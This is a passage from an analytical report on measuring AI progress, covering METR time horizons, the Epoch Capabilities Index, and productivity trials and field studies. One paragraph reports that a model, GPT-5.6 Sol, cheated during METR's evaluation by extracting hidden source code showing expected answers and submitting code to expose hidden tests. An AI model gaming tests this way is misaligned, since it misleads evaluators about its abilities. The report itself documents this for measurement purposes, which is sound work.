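The same reasoning justifies dropping the five-minute Turing test, because ELIZA's result and the effect of the character show how much the score depends on style. It also justifies dropping SWE-bench Verified, where the audit found specific faults that anyone can examine. ARC Prize has an even better defense, since it said before scores rose that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

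Moving the goalposts is evasion when someone accepts a test as sufficient, then rejects the result without having learned anything new about the test. An objection may also be evasive if it would disqualify most people. Scientific American mocks the idea that a machine must do PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market because "that's what it means to be human". ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation. These could be very useful for comparing models, but a machine that failed them might still be as capable as nearly everyone.

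Harder tests can also make AI seem to be getting worse or standing still. The same model, Opus 5.5, lost nine points between two versions of FrontierCode because the tasks changed. Anyone who judges the distance to human level by whichever test is currently unsolved will always conclude that AI has far to go.

Some skeptics reject tests before any machine passes them, so they aren't changing their standards in response to progress. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), Melanie Mitchell says that none of the proposed tests for AGI is satisfactory. She calls it misguided, for instance, to count a machine as AGI because it can work out how to make a million dollars online. But a skeptic who never accepts any test can't be proved wrong, and so can't make a forecast that others could check.

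Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts, by bringing them closer. According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3, a result that the test's designers had said would not be enough. The bet between Marcus and Brundage prevents moves in either direction because they agreed on the tasks and the pass mark in advance. If Marcus loses, he will have to pay even if he still argues that the AI isn't AGI.

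## Trend measures built from many tasks and benchmarks

ARC-AGI-3 scores went from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in about six months, so the test can't show how fast AI improved before or after that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Researchers therefore combine many tasks or benchmarks into one measure to follow progress over several years. METR expresses its best-known measure in human working time, and Epoch AI places models on a scale of abstract points. Forecasters often extend both trends to predict when AI will reach a milestone.

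### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR describes how it calculates time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR first times how long each task takes people, paying professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to work as quickly as they can. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For example, if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Understanding AI describes a task that takes people about eight hours, in which they speed up a program for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it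 to run on graphics chips.

The AI agent then attempts each task six times, usually with the same instructions and tools as the people. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*H*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *H* is the 50% horizon. The slope *b* determines how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. Because the formula uses the logarithm of length, going from one hour to two matters as much as going from eight to 16.

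Suppose an agent has a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the agent's chance of completing it is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula equals 0.8. That length is ln(4)/0.6 ≈ 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours, which is close to the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

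The slope varies between models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours but an 80% horizon of one hour. This implies a slope of about 0.36, so the model was much less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon might suggest.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances on individual tasks can vary widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

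### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Understanding AI compares GPT-2, which could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could complete tasks that take them about three hours. That is a 5,400-fold increase in six and a half years, or a doubling about every six months.

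The pace has been faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks, increasing it from 170 to 228, and recalculated the trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it becomes 3.6 times longer in a year, while doubling every 89 days makes it 17 times longer. The table also shows that the choice of tasks affects the trend. With the revised tasks, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes progress between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

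Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it was to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too low. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours.

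The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. For example, counting people's failed attempts, which METR had ignored, made the tasks look harder and raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles too, so the doubling time stays the same.

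An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem to take less time than a typical professional needs, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

### METR's update of November 2026

By autumn the old tasks were nearly useless for comparing the best models. METR responded on November 20 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks, open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and METR's own capability index, the MCI.

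The trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had considered likely for the end of the year.

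The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

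But models are improving at judgment too. METR described Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can barely meet this standard and still not be one METR would want to use. The ratings show that models have improved but not how quickly, because nobody knows how far apart the two grades are. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

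METR had already started to rely less on the time horizon. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it used just five tasks over ten business days. One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another was to evaluate a set of conceptual arguments.

Measurement is getting harder, partly because it is expensive to time people on long tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the others. Timing three professionals on a single month-long task would take about 500 hours of paid work, and some of them might fail. METR also needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because the software breaks and reviewers have to check suspicious runs.

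Cheating makes the results less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others its trial submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating.

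### Turning a horizon into a date

Forecasters often use a working month as a milestone. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a month has about 167. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 24 months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or about 12 months at one every 3.5 months. Counting from Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the milestone would come in spring 2028 at the old rate or spring 2027 at the faster one.

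The later result for GPT-6 Astra gives a similar date. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace. OpenAI released the model in September 2026, so the trend would reach 167 hours in spring 2027.

These dates assume that a 50% success rate is enough. Using the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, and assuming that it stays the same, one can also work out when agents would reach higher success rates on month-long tasks:

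| Success rate | Doublings from a 16-hour horizon | One doubling every 7 months | One doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 80% | 5.7 | 40 months | 20 months |
| 99% | 11.0 | 77 months | 39 months |

The required success rate therefore affects the date even more than the choice between the old and new doubling times. If the current horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by only about four months at the fast rate, or eight at the slow one. The last row is the least certain, because METR doesn't measure 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

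The doubling time could also change again. Many people expect it to keep shrinking, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.5 months, an infinite number of doublings would take only 3.5/0.1 = 35 months. An infinite task length is absurd if taken literally, but it represents the idea that at some point the length of a task stops being an obstacle.

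A reader of Todd's essay objected that people don't develop in this way. A junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project for years. Long projects require more of the same skills, but also new ones, such as deciding what to build. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the trend must speed up, though it doesn't show that the trend will slow down. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted steady doubling much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. The faster doubling since then could be a temporary burst, a lasting change of pace or the start of a continuing acceleration.

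### Whether a month-long horizon would be human level

Even if the date is right, a month-long horizon could fall well short of human-level AI. The people METR times start with no background on the project, so they are comparable to a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced employee who knows the code and the client might finish the same task in a fraction of the time, so an AI with a one-month horizon may not be able to do what that employee does in a month.

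The tasks also come from a few fields in which AI is unusually strong. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. An ability with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is almost two years if horizons double every 3.5 months and almost four years if they double every seven months.

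Most jobs are also messier than METR's original tasks, in that they involve other people and no program can check whether the work is good. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the tasks its employees give its models.

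Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure this gap. Based on the best models' scores on other benchmarks, Naam estimates that their 80% horizon should have been 26.7 hours by September 1, 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam compares benchmark and real-work horizons for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

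The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high. Doubling every 3.6 months from METR's result of about three hours for Mythos Preview would have given about eight hours by September. That is still 40 times as long as 12 minutes, so the gap is real even if Naam exaggerates it.

Real tasks often fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an unclear request or missing information, so the gap doesn't mean that AI can only do jobs of a few minutes. These problems can ruin short tasks too, which makes the slope in METR's formula shallower. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 120 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would have an 80% horizon of eight minutes. Some requests may also be impossible, so a fair comparison would have to include how often people succeed at the same requests.

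AI can also succeed at tasks far longer than its measured horizon. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. These projects would take a person weeks or months, but they come with unusually exact specifications. OpenAI's model also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI, and a well-defined problem that takes years may be easier for it than a confusing one that takes an afternoon.

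A month-long horizon is therefore best understood as a milestone in software and research engineering. Reaching it would matter a great deal, partly because AI companies could use agents this capable to develop better AI. But a forecaster who treats it as the arrival of human-level AI must also assume that the agents will be reliable enough, that their performance in other fields will catch up, and that their skills will carry over to messy work.

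### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many existing benchmarks, 41 according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one number for each model, without requiring anyone to time people. The main difficulty is that no model has scores on every benchmark. Older models were never run on the newest ones, and developers no longer run new models on the easiest.

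Epoch solves this with a method from education called item response theory, which makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch knows only the scores, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best explain the results.

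Overlapping benchmark results make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and an old model scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second. According to the formula, the second benchmark is about 20 points harder. If a new model then scores 50% on the second benchmark, it is about 20 points more capable than the old one, even if it never took the first.

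The slopes matter because some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others. Epoch compares two that have the same difficulty, 145.4 points:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs, can track progress for much longer than ARC-AGI, the original version of the ARC puzzles. But ARC-AGI is better at distinguishing between models whose ability is close to its difficulty.

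Epoch chose the index's scale arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon (Epoch AI). At that rate, the 20-point gap between the two models corresponds to four doublings, or a 16-fold increase in task length.

### Why a nearly perfect score carries little information

When a model scores *p* on a benchmark, a small gain in capability raises its expected score by *α* × *p*(1 − *p*) per point of capability. With a slope *α* of 0.1, one point of capability adds 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but only 0.1 to a score of 99%.

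Scores also contain random noise unrelated to capability. In Epoch's formula this noise is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score, so it shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the effect of capability does. If the noise is 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, it is about two percentage points at 99%. Dividing the noise by the effect of capability gives the uncertainty in the model's index value, which is about 10/2.5 = 4 index points at a score of 50% and 2/0.1 = 20 at 99%.

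Statisticians measure information by the inverse of the squared uncertainty. The uncertainty is five times larger at a score of 99% than at 50%, so the 99% score carries about 25 times less information (0.5 × 0.5 divided by 0.99 × 0.01). It would take about 25 separate benchmarks at 99% to learn as much about a model as from one at 50%. A score of 1% is as uninformative as one of 99%.

If the best models scored 99% on every benchmark, Epoch could tell that their ability was far above the difficulty of the tests, but not how far. Epoch therefore includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. The index can outlast any single benchmark, but only if researchers keep making harder ones.

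### Whether progress has accelerated

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether progress had sped up since 2023. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index of results on WeirdML. The simplest curve was a straight line, which means steady progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a particular date.

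A complicated curve can fit past data well and still make bad predictions. Epoch therefore fitted each curve to only the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the following six months. Epoch then added one result to the data used for fitting and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The curve that did best across them was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for, but Epoch also had too little early data on WeirdML to be sure.

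Written reasoning seems to matter a great deal. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models on 43 benchmarks when they have to answer without it. Under that condition, models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% horizon of only about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two horizons aren't directly comparable, but the slower growth fits Epoch's explanation. Epoch can't say how much of the change came from the reasoning, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

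Two straight lines describe a single change to a faster pace, while an accelerating curve describes progress that keeps getting faster. This difference matters a great deal to forecasters, but Epoch's data can't show which is right, because several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well. The most recent evidence suggests another speed-up, at least at one company. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

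The three accelerating measures also aren't independent. They mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on huge numbers of problems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the acceleration in both the ECI and the time horizon could come from a shared flaw. If companies train for whatever researchers can easily test, both measures could rise faster than general ability. WeirdML's steady progress is some evidence for this, because it is the one measure developers seem to have neglected. Even so, the faster progress at programming and mathematics is real, and both fields matter for building AI.

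### What one number can't show

An index works well for ranking models and showing whether progress has sped up or slowed, because results on different benchmarks tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. The benchmarks probably agree partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Two models can have the same index value but quite different strengths, as Epoch found when it tried Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work.

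The index also doesn't show where human level falls. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to add people as if they were another model, using their scores on the same benchmarks, but finds that some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI, which a scale with only one kind of difficulty can't represent. Suppose people beat a model by 95% to 20% on one benchmark and lose by 20% to 95% on another. The first result puts people above the model and the second puts them below it, so no single position fits both. The analysis therefore replaces the single scale with four separate skills, which brings back the problem of deciding which skills a machine needs before it counts as human-level.

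Abilities that no benchmark covers don't affect the index. If none of the 41 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers last week's work, for example, a model could gain 20 points without improving at this. Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. A specialized model may score low even if it is excellent in its field.

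Anyone who uses the index in a forecast also has to specify the version. Epoch recalculates all the values together whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change slightly without being retested. Epoch may also revise the two fixed points of the scale later. Companies make their own versions with different benchmarks, too. Todd notes that on Anthropic's version, Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months, while on Epoch's version, outsiders' estimates put it on trend.

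## Experiments and field studies of productivity

Because most jobs are messier than benchmark tasks, researchers also measure uplift, meaning how much more people get done with AI than without it. If models are as capable as their scores suggest, people who use them at work should get much more done.

The main difficulty in measuring AI's effect on productivity is estimating what the same people would have done without it. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and they may use it only for tasks that suit it. Randomized trials address this by randomly assigning who may use AI, or on which tasks, so the groups being compared should otherwise be alike.

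### Slower, but feeling faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran in early 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The same people worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

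The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before they started, they expected AI to reduce their completion times by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced them by 20%. The slowdown means they got about 16% less done per hour, whereas their estimate afterwards implied 25% more.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the time savings that the developers reported.

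This result is out of date as a measure of AI because the models were far weaker than today's. The gap between perceived and measured speed still matters because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. When METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI increased the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this was because its staff had the earlier finding in mind.

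Other trials had found the opposite effect. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave a random subset of their developers an AI tool that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which may partly explain why METR's veterans, who knew their code very well, did not gain at all.

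### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report these estimates:

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
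| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The direction changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, though both newer intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

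Leaving out tasks can greatly change a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI shortens seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to two hours each. The total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. But if the developer submits only the seven tasks where AI saves the least time, the measured saving is only 10%.

The lower pay probably contributed too. METR paid $50 an hour, compared with $150 in the first trial. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one didn't finish any.

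Recorded time had also become a poor measure, because some developers now worked on something else while an agent was busy. For example, three tasks might take two hours each by hand or three hours each with agents. If the agents work in parallel, all three tasks are done in three hours instead of the six needed by hand, but comparing the time per task would suggest that AI made the developer 50% slower.

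METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest a material speed-up, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. The estimates alone are weak evidence for the speed-up. The case for it depends mostly on the direction of the bias and on what developers told METR. Relying on developers' accounts is a weakness, because developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed.

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. The pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains an existing model further). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

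Everyone does the same task, so participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Counting only the hours a person actively works also avoids confusion over agents running in the background. However, the 1.8 measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not how much faster either makes people than they would be without it, and one task can't represent a whole job.

Even a willing group without AI may no longer be a fair baseline. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. If programmers react the same way, a trial that takes away their usual tools will exaggerate how much those tools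 add to what they could do before they had them. This bias is opposite to the one caused by missing tasks, and nobody knows how large it is.

### A company that tried to double its output

Field studies avoid the problem of persuading people to work without AI, because they use records of ordinary work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

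The company reached its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To work out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among developers who weren't using it. For example, if new users go from 20 pull requests to 36 while the others go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.8/1.2, or a factor of 1.5.

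Their main estimate is that AI increased developers' output by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate AI's effect because they attribute a company-wide surge in output in early 2026 to timing rather than to AI. The data can't confirm this, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which made the comparison weakest when output was highest.

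The public target doesn't seem to have led people to split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. The company also didn't undo a larger share of the changes afterwards.

Code review did suffer. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The steady rate of reversals suggests that there was no large increase in obviously broken code. But teams can only reverse the mistakes they notice, and they may have missed some because fewer people were reviewing the code closely.

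### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI beyond pull requests, which are an intermediate product, to published software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing them with people whose AI use was undetected. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check that it wasn't just picking up bursts of activity.

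The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

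Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Some measures are easy to inflate, which explains part of the difference. For instance, AI may write 100 lines where a person would write 20. But Demirer and colleagues mainly blame bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, combine it with other people's work and decide when to release it, and AI has sped up these steps much less than writing code.

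METR (2026) uses a formula that shows how much bottlenecks matter. If a researcher spends a share *β* of their time coding before AI arrives, and AI makes coding *g* times faster, their overall output rises by a factor of

*U* = (*β* × *g*^(*σ*−1) + 1 − *β*)^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after they get AI.

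Suppose coding takes half of the researcher's time and becomes ten times faster. If *σ* is 2, extra code is a good substitute for other work, and output rises to 5.5 times its original level. If *σ* is 0.25, output only doubles, and even infinitely fast coding would raise it to only 2.5 times its original level. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25 for software, though they define it slightly differently, as the elasticity between what one stage produces and the human effort needed at the next.

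Counting releases could understate the benefit if each release contains more improvements than before. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for a similar effect in data from 718 companies. AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks that companies finished and put into use. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks. These tasks also didn't become larger, judging by how long an engineer would be expected to take. Reviews took longer and led to more revisions.

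The three studies report increases in pull requests of 23%, 46% and 150%. Much of the difference probably comes from whom they count. Chen and Stratton measure the effect on a whole company that adopts the tools, including employees who rarely use them. He and colleagues measure the effect on individual users at a company that paid for unlimited use. Demirer and colleagues report the increase for people who adopted all three generations of tools, including agents that can produce entire pull requests by themselves.

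The effect seems to get even smaller once software reaches the public. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### Success rates in everyday use

AI companies can also draw evidence from records of what customers ask their models to do. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an analysis of conversations from November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person.

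Some of the data came from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Claude's success rate on this data fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. For Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, the line would cross 50% only at about 19 hours. METR's time horizon for the same model was two hours.

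These three figures are compatible because METR gives every model the same tasks, while customers choose what to ask and tend to avoid requests they expect to fail. People who chat with Claude can also split a long job into steps and correct mistakes along the way, so the 19-hour figure is for a person and a model working together.

The user's skill matters too. In a later report on data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users. Among users doing the same narrowly defined tasks, the advantage was still about three points. The longer-term users may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it.

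Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*). That is no better than Anthropic's figure for a model from 2025, probably because OpenAI's tasks were harder or its standard was stricter.

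AI's failures also reduce its economic benefit. Anthropic had estimated from the time saved on each task that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth over ten years. When it multiplied the time savings by the success rates, the estimate fell to 1.2 points based on Claude.ai and 1.0 based on the API. Allowing for bottlenecks as well, with an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks within a job, lowered the estimates to 0.8 and 0.6 points. All of these estimates are based on AI staying as it was in late 2025, so they are poor forecasts of its effect on productivity over the decade.

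### From productivity to ability

Suppose a software company hired 100 excellent programmers but no additional reviewers or managers. Code would pile up, and releases would increase only a little. A small effect of AI on releases is therefore not evidence that AI programs worse than people do.

A large effect on output doesn't show that AI has reached human level. Autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, is not human-level AI, but in the study by Demirer and colleagues it more than tripled the number of lines developers wrote, by itself.

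The same tools can have very different effects within one company. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This difference may not all be due to AI, since more productive people may use it more. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could have been due to chance. Uplift can therefore rise because more people use AI, or use it on newer projects, even if the models don't improve.

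The gap between coding and releases may be more informative than either figure alone. If AI could review code, choose what to build and judge when a product is ready as well as people can, companies could use it for those steps too, and the gap should shrink. Forecasters could watch for this, although companies would need time to reorganize. Forecasters would also have to check that quality held up, because a company can also narrow the gap by reviewing code less carefully.

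## What lab staff report about their own productivity

Productivity studies take months, so the models they cover are often out of date when the results appear. AI companies can learn about a new model's effect on productivity sooner by asking their own staff, who use new models weeks or months before the public does.

Companies also ask their staff because automated tests have become too easy. Anthropic designed its tests of AI research ability to rule out dangerous capabilities. A model that fails them can't do a researcher's job, but passing doesn't prove that a model can. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model passed most of these tests. In one, it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster with an experimental harness. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model still failed to write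 a good enough compiler for an unfamiliar programming language. Because most of the tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey to decide whether the model could replace a researcher.

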